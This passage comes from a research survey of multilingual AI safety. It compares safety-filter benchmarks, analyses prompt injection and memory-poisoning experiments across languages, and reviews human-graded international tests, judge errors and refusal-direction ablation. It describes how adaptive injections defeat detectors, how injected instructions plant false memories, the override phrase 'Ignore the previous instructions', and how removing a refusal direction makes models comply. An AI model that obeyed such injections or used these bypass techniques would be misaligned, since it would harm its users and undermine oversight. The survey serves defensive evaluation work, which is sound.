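Qwen3Guard reports support for 119 languages, far more than PolyGuard. The model was trained on a mix of collected and machine-written examples. Its 8-billion-parameter version averages 86.2 on the seven English benchmarks in HaloGuard 1.0, but only 30.3 on UbuntuGuard's African-language conversations with English rules. UbuntuGuard had hoped that the model's multilingual base would make up for its lack of explicit training in African languages. The model scored only 63.7 on the same test in English, so some of the difficulty lies in the task.

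The filter also has three verdicts (safe, controversial and unsafe), and the middle one complicates comparisons. Chua and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag. Counting it as safe would yield fewer false alarms and more missed attacks from the same results.

#### CREST

CREST has only about half a billion parameters and is meant to work in 100 languages. Bansal and Mishra translated 30,000 English training examples from Aegis 2.0 into 12 other languages. To choose the languages, they fed translations of MultiJail into a model that reads 100 languages, sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly the model represented them, and picked one or two from each group.

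Training in Hindi is meant to help with related languages too, and to some extent it does. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly better than the 85.6 of a version trained on Sindhi. Training on Chinese helped less with the Indic group, averaging 82.7 compared with 86.3 for Hindi.

Bansal and Mishra give separate scores for 17 of the 100 languages: English, five other European languages with plenty of text, and 11 they class as low-resource, including Hausa, Thai and Icelandic. The larger version averages 86.3 in English across six test sets, and its lowest average is 82.6, in Icelandic.

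A gap of less than four points may be misleading because some of the six test sets contain only harmful requests, and a filter can score higher on those by flagging more requests, harmful or not. On one such set, CREST scored 88.4 in Thai and 82.8 in English. On the Aegis test set, which has both harmful and harmless items, it scored 85.2 in English, 79.8 in Thai, 78.3 in Hausa and 78.0 in Icelandic.

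All the tests in the 11 low-resource languages are machine translations, like CREST's training data, so CREST may score higher on them than it would on text written by native speakers. The larger version of CREST scored only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of examples labeled according to local norms. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result shows the limits of relying on translation.

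#### HaloGuard 1.0

HaloGuard's developers generated its English training data with AI models, then translated part of it into 46 languages. About 37% of the training records are in English. The developers translated each harmful request together with a harmless one on the same topic, to avoid the false alarms that their early design produced.

A second AI model was supposed to confirm that translations of harmful requests kept the original intent, but in an Amharic trial it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate. The developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. They also left out the stories, roles and other tricks that attackers wrap around requests, because those were specific to English. The weekly attack contests that supply new training data accept only English submissions, although contestants may disguise the English in codes. HaloGuard's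 training data outside English therefore consisted mostly of plain requests, and its defense against elaborate jailbreaks in Thai or Hindi depends on what carries over from English.

The smaller version averages 90.9 on English benchmarks and 86.1 on PolyGuardPrompts. Its lowest F1 for any language group is 66.2, for Indic languages, mainly because it flags so much harmless text. The results have no row for African languages, although seven were in the training data.

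None of these scores applies to prompt injection. Chua and colleagues excluded the filters' jailbreak categories, and HaloGuard checks the user's prompt but not the documents an assistant retrieves.

### Harmless messages that filters block

HaloGuard's developers published false alarms and missed attacks separately, so their results show an error that an F1 score can conceal. These are the figures for the smaller version:

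| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script languages | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic languages | 68.5% | 5.8% |

In the Indic group, HaloGuard caught 94.2% of the attacks, enough to pass a test suite that contains only attacks and has a pass mark of 90%. The version with five times as many parameters still flagged 60.7% of the harmless prompts.

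According to the paper, every group's false alarm rate is well above the English rate, but the 4.3% English rate used for comparison comes from a different set of English benchmarks. On the same test, the English rate is 22.1%. Most groups do about as well as English or better, and only those in the last two rows do clearly worse.

Those rows may cover fewer languages than their labels suggest. The table's overall averages match exactly if the test is PolyGuardPrompts and each of its 17 languages counts once. They don't fit the 46 languages of the training data. PolyGuardPrompts contains only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. If this reading is correct, 68.5% is the false-positive rate for Hindi alone, and Bengali, Tamil and Vietnamese have no score. It would also explain why African languages are missing. The developers are reassured that two multilingual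 tests both averaged 86.1, but these may well be the same test.

The cause of the false alarms is unclear. The developers attribute them to a shortage of harmful training examples, which they say is greatest in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups. But by their own figures, harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where false alarms are far less common. A general tendency to flag non-Latin scripts can't fully explain the false alarms either, since Chinese and Arabic prompts fare about as well as English ones.

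The larger version of CREST has an F1 of 93.3 on MultiJail's harmful requests but 69.8 on XSTest, which includes many harmless questions with alarming words. Both scores combine several languages, so they don't show which languages have the false alarms. CREST also scored 92.5 on CSRT's code-switched attacks, compared with 53.1 for DuoGuard, but neither score covers harmless messages that mix languages.

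If a test set has too few harmless messages, a filter can score well by flagging everything. About 77% of RabakBench's messages are harmful, so a filter that flagged every message would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any score in the table of Singapore's languages.

Real traffic, by contrast, usually contains far more harmless messages than attacks. Suppose HaloGuard screens 1,000 Hindi messages, ten of them harmful, and makes errors at the rates in its Indic row. It would catch nine of the ten harmful messages and flag about 680 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one in 70 flagged messages would be harmful. A company that got complaints about so many false alarms would probably switch the filter off for its Hindi-speaking users.

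## Prompt injection in other languages: agent experiments and attacks found on real websites

A prompt injection test can involve three languages, because the user's request, the document and the injected instruction can each be in a different one, while a test with harmful requests involves only the language of the request. For example, someone might ask an assistant in Korean to compare hotels, and the assistant might open an English page where a guest review contains an instruction in Russian. With 12 languages, there are 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations. Most injection benchmarks cover only the one in which everything is in English.

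Three experiments each changed mainly one language, either that of the user's request, the document or the injected instructions. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2026) translated users' requests to AI agents into eleven languages. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) planted English instructions in documents written in 20 other languages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a small trial with translated injections. BrowseSafe++, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, differs from these experiments in that most of its injections come from live websites.

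| | User's request | Document | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFUSE | English | English | English |
| Hofman and colleagues | 12 languages | English | Unclear |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | English | 20 other languages | English |
| Google DeepMind | English | English | English, German, Spanish, French, Chinese |
| Chen and colleagues | No language label | As found | As found |

### The user's language

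Hofman and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu and the AI developer Cohere, took 805 tasks from four English benchmarks: 400 from the Agent Security Benchmark and 405 from three tests of ability, GAIA (general assistant work), MATH (mathematics) and SWE-Bench (software bugs). Each task comes in English and eleven translations, which makes 9,660 versions. The web pages, code and tools that the agents use stay in English, because the researchers think most speakers of other languages use agents this way today.

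In the security tasks, an attacker tries to make an agent, such as a travel or legal assistant, take a harmful action. The attacks include poisoned memories and misuse of tools as well as prompt injections. These are the attack success rates for agents built on two different models:

| Language of the task | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7% | 48.2% |
| Chinese | 58.7% | 44.7% |
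| Portuguese | 57.0% | 63.8% |
| Japanese | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| Hindi | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| Korean | 53.0% | 57.0% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 51.6% |
| Hebrew | 40.5% | 57.1% |
| German | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Russian | 39.5% | 61.5% |
| Italian | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Spanish | 39.2% | 57.6% |

With GPT-5-mini, English was the safest language, and the average for the other eleven was 47.3%. The gaps between English and both Italian and Spanish are about the smallest that 400 tasks can distinguish from chance, but the gaps for the five worst languages are far too large to be chance.

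How the languages rank by safety depends heavily on the model. Chinese was the least safe language for GPT-5-mini but the safest for Qwen2, which comes from a Chinese developer. German was the least safe for Qwen2 but among the safer ones for GPT-5-mini. In a second set of scores, probably also for Qwen2, attacks succeeded slightly less often in Arabic and Japanese than in English. Testers therefore can't assume that one "hard" language will expose the weaknesses of every agent.

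Bad translation could explain some of the gaps. Native speakers checked about a quarter of the translations and judged 94% of those good enough to answer as if they were in English. But the published ratings don't include Chinese, the language with the largest gap for GPT-5-mini.

Hofman and colleagues also translated every non-English task back into English before the agent read it, which helps separate translation errors from the effect of language. With GPT-5-mini, attack success fell from 57.0% to 30.5% for Portuguese and from 58.7% to 35.5% for Chinese, close to the English rate. Translation seems to have preserved the tasks well in these two languages, so the language itself is the likelier cause of the original gap. Attack success fell by only seven percentage points each for Hindi and Japanese, and it rose for Hebrew.

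Translating back into English removed about half the gap on average. Hofman and colleagues take the remaining half as a sign that agents reason less well across languages. This is doubtful, because the agents were reading English by then. The remaining gap more likely comes from changes in wording over two rounds of translation.

The paper is also unclear about the language of the attacks. It says in one place that the adversarial prompts were left unchanged, and in another that direct translations of English attacks got past the agents' safeguards. The results could therefore mean that agents are worse at resisting English instructions when the user writes in Chinese, or that they are worse at resisting Chinese instructions. A developer would need to know which, because in the second case an injection detector that reads only the document might help only if it worked in Chinese.

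#### How much of the input changes language

Agents' security and accuracy fell most on the benchmarks where translation changed the most text. When all the agents ran on GPT-5-mini, the attack success rate was 14.6 percentage points higher outside English, and accuracy on GAIA fell by nine or ten points. On MATH and SWE-Bench, where much of the input is formulas or code that translation leaves unchanged, the average loss was less than one point. Hofman and colleagues therefore advise developers to check how much ordinary language their agent's input contains.

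That is sensible advice, but the evidence for the link comes from only four benchmarks, which test different tasks. Solving an equation may depend less on the nuances of a request than planning a trip does. A stronger test would be to translate a quarter, half and then all of the same task. The average loss can also be small even when the loss in one language is large. For example, the original mathematics agent, which used GPT-4, solved 51.2% of the problems in English and 42.7% in Korean.

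### The document's language

Pulipaka and colleagues studied assistants with persistent memory, which save facts about a user for later conversations. In their attack, a document contains an instruction to save a false fact, such as that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The assistant may then act on it weeks later, when the document is gone. They counted an injection as successful if the assistant saved a memory with the meaning the attacker wanted.

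For the multilingual test, they used ten documents in each of 20 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Amharic, Burmese and Kirundi. All but 12 of the 200 documents were BBC articles. The injected instruction was always in English. This table compares the results, without any added defense, with those for 500 English documents:

| Model | English documents | Documents in other languages |
|---|---|---|
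| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 66.0% |

Five of the six models saved the false memory about as often as they did with English documents, even though an English instruction looks out of place in a Burmese article. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the language of the document. The sixth model, Kimi, saved the false memory less often, and the drop is too large to be explained by chance.

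Some defenses varied in effectiveness with the language of the document. One combined strict rules about saving memories with markers around untrusted text. An attack tuned to get past such defenses still succeeded against GPT-5.4 26.4% of the time with English documents and 49.5% of the time with non-English ones. Another defense, a set of rules refined by automated search, worked better outside English. With DeepSeek, the tuned attack succeeded 17.0% of the time with non-English documents, compared with 25.2% with English ones.

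Some of these differences may come from the kind of document, because the English documents include code, patents and legal filings, while the others are nearly all news.

Pulipaka and colleagues don't report results for each language. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which resisted only one of the 200 injections, so its results can't have varied much by language. Kimi resisted 25, which could be spread roughly evenly across the 20 languages or could include every injection in two languages and half of those in a third.

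The test uses only English injections, so it can't show whether an assistant would resist an instruction in Burmese. It also stops once the assistant has saved the false memory. With English documents, the researchers also tested whether the assistant used that memory in later conversations. Many memory systems retrieve saved facts that are similar in meaning to the user's question, and they might retrieve an English memory less often when the question is in Amharic.

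### The language of the injected instruction

In a brief test, Google DeepMind translated English prompt injections into German, Spanish, French and Chinese and retested them on Gemini 2.0 without added defenses. The injections, generated by an automated attack, were meant to make the model send an attacker the user's passport number. Translation weakened 74% of them, including most of the highly effective ones, but some of the less effective ones became stronger, especially in Chinese.

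The researchers call this a baseline, not a systematic study, and it does not show that other languages are safer. The automated attack had tuned the English wording against this model, so any rewording was likely to make the best injections less effective. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they translated polished jailbreaks into Korean. Some of the injections that scored highest in English were probably also lucky, and those would tend to do worse on a second try in any language. It would be fairer to run the automated attack from scratch in each language and compare the best results.

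The same report describes a defense whose effectiveness may depend on the writing system. It inserts a special marker into untrusted text every eight characters, which breaks up the words of an injection so that the model is less likely to read them as an instruction. "Ignore the previous instructions" has 32 characters in English, so the markers cut it into at least four pieces. The Chinese equivalent can fit into seven characters, so it may contain no marker. The researchers therefore expect the defense to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese. They report no test of this, and an English-only test suite would miss the problem.

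Another defense in the report compares the agent's next action with the user's request, without reading the document. It raises an alarm if, for example, the agent tries to send an email when the user only asked for a summary. This was the strongest defense the researchers tested, even against attacks that adapted to it. Because the defense doesn't see the injection, the injection's language should matter much less, but the user's language could matter a lot. Which language a test should vary therefore depends on what the defense reads.

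### Injections on live websites

Experiments show what injections in other languages could do, but not how often attackers use them. BrowseSafe++ is more informative about frequency. It contains 38,675 pairs, each a web page with an injection and the same page without it. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a live website that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 come from the older BrowseSafe benchmark. Chen and colleagues rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy but kept their languages and left the injections unchanged.

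English appears in 89% of the injections but on only 78% of the pages. These are the counts for some of the languages (text in several languages counts under each):

| Language | Pages | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| English | 29,999 | 34,457 |
| Russian | 3,210 | 708 |
| Spanish | 2,338 | 1,475 |
| Portuguese | 1,674 | 670 |
| Chinese | 1,486 | 340 |
| French | 1,180 | 734 |
| Japanese | 840 | 85 |
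| Korean | 768 | 75 |
| German | 653 | 350 |
| Hindi | 365 | 18 |
| Bengali | 39 | 0 |
| Tamil | 34 | 0 |
| Swahili | 1 | 0 |

In about 9,400 of the pairs (24.4%), the injection shares no language with its page. The most common case is an English injection on a page in another language. For example, at least 755 of the 840 Japanese pages have an injection that contains no Japanese. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a combination that is common on real websites, though they left out injections in languages other than English.

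The training portion covers these languages hardly better than the test portion does, with just 14 injections in Hindi and none in Bengali, Tamil or Swahili. A detector trained on BrowseSafe++ would have to handle a Bengali injection using only what it had learned from other languages.

### Whether English-heavy tests simply match real attacks

A vendor could use these figures to defend a test suite that is mostly in English. If nine out of ten real injections contain English, a suite with the same proportions gives a fair estimate of how many attacks a detector will stop. Testers have limited time, and testing a thousand Tamil injections would use it on an attack that this browser agent apparently never encountered. Deliberate use of several languages also seems rare, since only 168 of the 38,675 injections have the attack type "multilanguage".

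Chen and colleagues' collection method could have inflated the English share. All the live pages came from one deployed browser agent, so they reflect where its users go. The researchers kept every page that the agent's own injection classifier had flagged, about 603,000, and added up to 3,000 a day that matched one of 25 text patterns. The pattern-matched pages made up nearly half of the 1.15 million candidates, but the researchers don't list the patterns or give their languages. If the patterns match English phrases, they would have missed many injections in Korean.

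Three AI models then voted twice each on whether a page contained a real injection, and about 58,000 pages received the four of six votes needed to be kept. Like the classifier, these models may recognize injections less reliably in languages other than English. The page counts exclude any injection that any of these steps missed, so the absence of Swahili injections from the counts is very weak evidence that attackers don't write them.

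Still, the bias would have to be very large to overturn the basic finding. The benchmark has 4,218 injections with no English in them. If the collection had missed half of all such injections, the true English share would still be about 80%. English would lose its majority only if the collection had missed nearly nine in ten. The older BrowseSafe injections don't explain the majority either, because even if all 4,218 came from live websites, English would appear in 87% of the live injections. Most of the injections that this agent's users currently meet are very probably in English.

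Most injections in the real data contain some English, which supports including a lot of English in a test suite, but not limiting the suite to English injections on English pages. Such a suite would miss the English injections on Japanese or Russian pages, which make up much of the real data. It would also miss the 11% of injections that contain no English, which is a lot to ignore when an attacker needs to get past the product only once.

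#### Attackers can change their wording

The argument from frequencies also depends on attackers continuing to do what they do now. To test adaptive attacks, Chen and colleagues attacked seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks in a sandbox. They tried the original injection first. If it failed, an AI model used the agent's response to revise the injection's wording, formatting or position on the page, for up to 64 attempts in total.

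| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

Part of the increase may come from repeated attempts, because the original injection was tried once and revised versions were tried up to 63 more times. If GPT-5.5 had a 0.49% chance of following the original injection on every attempt at every task, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed on about 27% of the tasks. The observed figure was 65%, so revision probably helped a lot. For Flash-Lite, which had a higher starting rate, the same calculation gives 93%, almost exactly the observed result. Repeating the original injection 64 times would have shown how much the revisions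 added.

A good detector didn't stop these attacks either. Chen and colleagues trained one on their own data, and it blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. With that detector in front of Flash-Lite, attacks still succeeded on 84.2% of the tasks within 64 attempts, and nearly every successful injection had got past the detector. Its catch rate on fixed injections was a poor guide to how it would do against a persistent attacker.

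None of this shows that changing the language helps an attacker. The model that revised the injections could have written them in another language, but Chen and colleagues don't report whether it ever did or whether that worked. In Google DeepMind's trial, translation made most injections weaker. But the results show that today's injections are a poor measure of what attackers could do with more effort. Attackers may write in English mainly because it works well enough, and a detector that reliably blocked English injections would give them a reason to try something else.

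Injections that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of distinct live injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026, so a test suite built to match the attacks of 2025 would already be somewhat out of date. Because every live injection in the data has a date, the share of injections in other languages could be tracked over time in the same way.

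## International tests graded by people

Many of the experiments above used model judges to decide which answers were harmful. Governments have also run slower tests in which people who speak each language grade the answers and compare their grades with a model judge's.

The main example comes from a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Singapore's institute led the work, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes their tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

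The full English set has 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, using both human translators and machine translation, and native speakers checked them. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

Many of the jailbreaks consist of a rule, such as keeping a password secret, followed by an attempt to make the model break it. The testers put both in the same message, so it wasn't always obvious which instruction the model should follow.

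### Results by language and type of harm

The published results list the models as A and B without identifying which is which. On average across languages, 85.1% of A's answers and 73.7% of B's were acceptable. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results in every language. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English, including Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text.

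Protection was weakest against jailbreaks in every language tested and strongest for intellectual property in most of them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. The Korean team found 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked in either Korean or English but not both, because the model's answers differed. Of these, 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English, an imbalance that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

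On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for model A and about 14 points below the best for model B. The average gap between French and English was only about one point, but French was 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy prompts.

Some languages also had an easier test. Neither the Cantonese set nor the Farsi set included jailbreaks, and two-thirds of the 148 Cantonese prompts were about intellectual property. A high overall score in Cantonese would therefore not mean the models are safer in Cantonese than in Korean.

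The Frontier Model Forum cites this exercise to support its warning that safety can degrade outside English. The jailbreak results support that warning, but the organizers call their findings indicative and say their main purpose was to improve testing methods. The results come from one run per language, and several languages had only one grader.

### How often the judge and the graders disagreed

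At first, the automated grades looked broadly similar across languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary. Then people reviewed the answers and found errors, especially in languages with less training text, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full results give these disagreement rates:

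| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

The mix of prompts may partly explain this order. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that had them, and Cantonese had none. The amount of training text doesn't explain the order, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili.

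The rates may also include less serious disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal. The French team reports that the judge and the graders agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.3% disagreement rate if that rate covers only acceptability.

The Japanese team published enough detail to show which way the judge erred on 400 of the prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
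|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, also unacceptable to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable share, according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable share, according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge missed about half of model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of model 2's. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. With a pass mark of 85%, model 1 would have passed on the judge's grades but failed on the people's.

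The Japanese team considers the judge promising as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms. But a screening tool should miss very little, since people can sort out false alarms later but never see the harmful answers it lets through. The true miss rate could be even higher, because the graders could see the judge's verdicts while grading, which may have swayed them.

### How a judge can turn a fail into a pass

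Suppose a tester sends a model 200 attacks in English and the same 200 in Telugu, with a pass mark of 90% safe answers. The judge catches nearly all the harmful answers in English but misses most of them in Telugu. These numbers are invented:

| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 16 | 36 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 15 | 14 |
| True share of safe answers | 92% | 82% |
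| Share the judge reports as safe | 92.5% | 93% |

The model fails in Telugu, but the report shows a pass and even makes Telugu look slightly safer than English. The test suite has as many attacks in Telugu as in English, so a buyer who checks its language coverage would find nothing wrong, but the judge has not been tested.

If a judge never marks a harmless answer as harmful, the harmful share it reports is the true share multiplied by the fraction of harmful answers it detects. With a limit of 10%, a judge that detects half of the harmful answers would therefore pass any defense with a true harmful share of up to 20%.

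The overall disagreement rate would not clearly show that the judge misses harmful answers. In the Telugu example, the judge disagrees with people on only 22 of 200 answers, or 11%, close to the real figure for Mandarin. Most answers are safe and easy to grade, so a judge can agree with people on nearly all of those and still miss most of the harmful ones.

### Why the judge and the graders disagreed

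The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often treated the warning as enough. For example, one prompt asked how to launch a deepfake advertisement using a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models refused in English. Both replied to the Telugu version in English, and one gave a step-by-step procedure with a short section on ethics at the end. The judge accepted that answer because of the ethics section. Since the answer was in English, difficulty reading Telugu probably didn't cause the mistake.

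Other errors were more closely tied to language and culture. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of a response. The judge also flagged a Farsi ballad about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition but accepted the English version. The hero had an Afghan name in Farsi and was called Caleb in English.

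Graders also had local knowledge that a translated answer key would lack. The Cantonese grader, who judged answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was harmless in Canada because the poem's copyright had expired there.

Human graders also make mistakes. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Still, when a prompt got different grades in English and another language, a real difference between the answers was the cause more than 80% of the time. Differences between graders caused the rest, which matters when the gap between two languages is only a few points.

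Local graders may have no say in the rest of the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models or define the measures.

### Other checks on model judges

Some AI judges do well in several languages. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge's safe-or-unsafe verdicts agreed closely with people's in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.84). *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers and found a lower average kappa across languages, 0.63.

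*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found a much larger difference between languages. One safety filter agreed with human graders on all 50 Korean answers but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. A second filter agreed with them on 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili. The graders worked from Korean translations of every answer, so some of the filters' apparent errors in Swahili may come from the translation.

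Agreement seems to hold up better when the judge isn't grading harm. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tests whether AI agents complete tasks, found kappas of 0.89 to 0.97 across languages on the cases its judge had to decide. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a judge that compared the quality of two answers agreed with people about equally well in English, Korean and Chinese. Neither result is much evidence of whether a judge will notice a dangerous answer that opens with a polite warning.

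The network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. But the guidance mainly covers tests of ability and excludes tests of safeguards.

### The later exercise on AI agents

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's next exercise, which tested two AI agents in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. In each language, each agent had 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya contributed ten of the fraud tasks, so local knowledge shaped some of the tasks as well as the grading.

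The larger agent, A, passed 57% to 60% of the English tasks, depending on the chapter of the report. It passed 51% in French and Kiswahili and 40% in Korean. The smaller agent, B, did better in French (35%) than in English (24%). The Korean team also compared grades for the same tasks in English and Korean. In 50 cases an agent passed in English and failed in Korean, and in nine cases the reverse happened.

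In each language, 38 of the tasks contained a prompt injection. The institutes translated these tasks and the text returned by the agents' tools, whereas the injection experiments described earlier mostly changed one language at a time. These are agent A's pass rates (the Kiswahili and Mandarin totals combine separate results for fraud and leaks):

| Language | Injection tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 79% |
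| English | 66% |
| Hindi | 61% |
| Japanese | 58% |
| Telugu | 53% |
| Mandarin | 39% |

The gap between English and Japanese is only three tasks, but between Kiswahili and Mandarin it is 15, which is too large to be due to chance alone, though different teams graded Kiswahili and Mandarin.

A high score may also mean that the agent could not carry out the attack. The Farsi team found that both agents resisted injections better in Farsi than in English but also made many more failed tool calls. The team suspects that the agents were worse at following injected Farsi instructions, and expects safety in Farsi to fall as the agents become more capable. An agent that passes while struggling with a language may therefore fail the same test after its next upgrade.

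This time the organizers used two judges and kept their verdicts out of the main grading sheet. One judge's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other's on 23% to 41%, much more often than in the earlier exercise. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in the earlier exercise, so one judge's good record grading chatbot answers in a language is weak evidence that another judge can grade agents in that language.

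The developer of the less reliable judge claims support only for English. In one task, a user told the agents to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code. Human graders found that both agents carried out the harmful request in English and in Telugu. The judge marked the English run as a fail and the Telugu run as a pass.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

The joint exercises used fixed prompts, but people can also look for failures themselves. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a contest that Singapore's digital regulator ran in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The 54 experts who attended in person came from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people took part online. They tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages such as Thai, Hindi and Vietnamese.

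The contest did not test whether models refuse dangerous requests, so it is only indirectly relevant to most of the defenses discussed here. It does show why grading matters, since trained annotators accepted 3,222, or about 61%, of the 5,313 answers that participants submitted as biased. Local participants also found failures that a translated English test might omit. For example, asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people drew out bias more readily than asking which has the ugliest.

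IMDA reports that 69.4% of the successful prompts were in regional languages and 30.6% were in English, and takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in regional languages. But these shares also depend on how many prompts participants wrote in each language. If participants had written 1,000 prompts in regional languages and 440 in English, equal success rates would have produced almost the same split. Some participants were probably also better at finding subtle bias in their own language, as IMDA acknowledges.

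IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second contest, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI applications.

Tests like these take a lot of skilled labor, and models change faster than people can grade them. The exercise with Mistral Large and Gemma 2 took place in the months before February 2025, and developers have since replaced both models. Because of the cost, IMDA is looking for ways to automate its testing. Automation would make the reliability of model judges in each language even more important.

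## Whether an English result predicts results in other languages

Testing every language is expensive, especially when people grade the answers, so developers have good reason to hope that English results predict results in other languages. The best argument that they do starts from the fact that a model uses one set of weights for all languages. If it recognizes a request for nerve agent instructions in much the same way in English and in Thai, and the same internal process then produces the refusal, a thousand English tests also test most of the process behind a Thai refusal.

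Some experiments support the idea that English results predict results in other languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), switching off a small set of neurons that other languages share with English made attacks in those languages much more successful. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), extra training that strengthened shared pathways made models safer even in languages it left out. The best-known evidence concerns the refusal direction.

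### How researchers find a refusal direction

As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in them that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers:

1. They give the model harmful requests that it tends to refuse, and harmless ones, and record the activations at the same layer and position.
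2. They average each group and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a candidate refusal direction.
3. They remove that direction from the activations while the model answers new requests. If the refusals disappear, the model needs the direction in order to refuse.

To remove the direction, researchers replace each activation *x* with *x* − *r*(*r*·*x*), where *r* is the direction scaled to length 1. This leaves the rest of *x* unchanged. They can also add the direction, which should make the model refuse more.

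In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English requests into 13 languages and tested models on 572 harmful requests per language. Removing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in every language where the model had previously refused reliably. Adding a refusal direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

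The words "safety-aligned" in the title are an important restriction. These are the shares of harmful requests that three small open models complied with before anyone changed their activations:

| Model | English | French | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 2.3% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

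(The paper's text gives 74.9% for Qwen in Yoruba.) All three models complied with most of the harmful requests in Yoruba. Llama would have passed an English test with a 98% refusal rate.

### Why a shared direction did not protect Yoruba speakers

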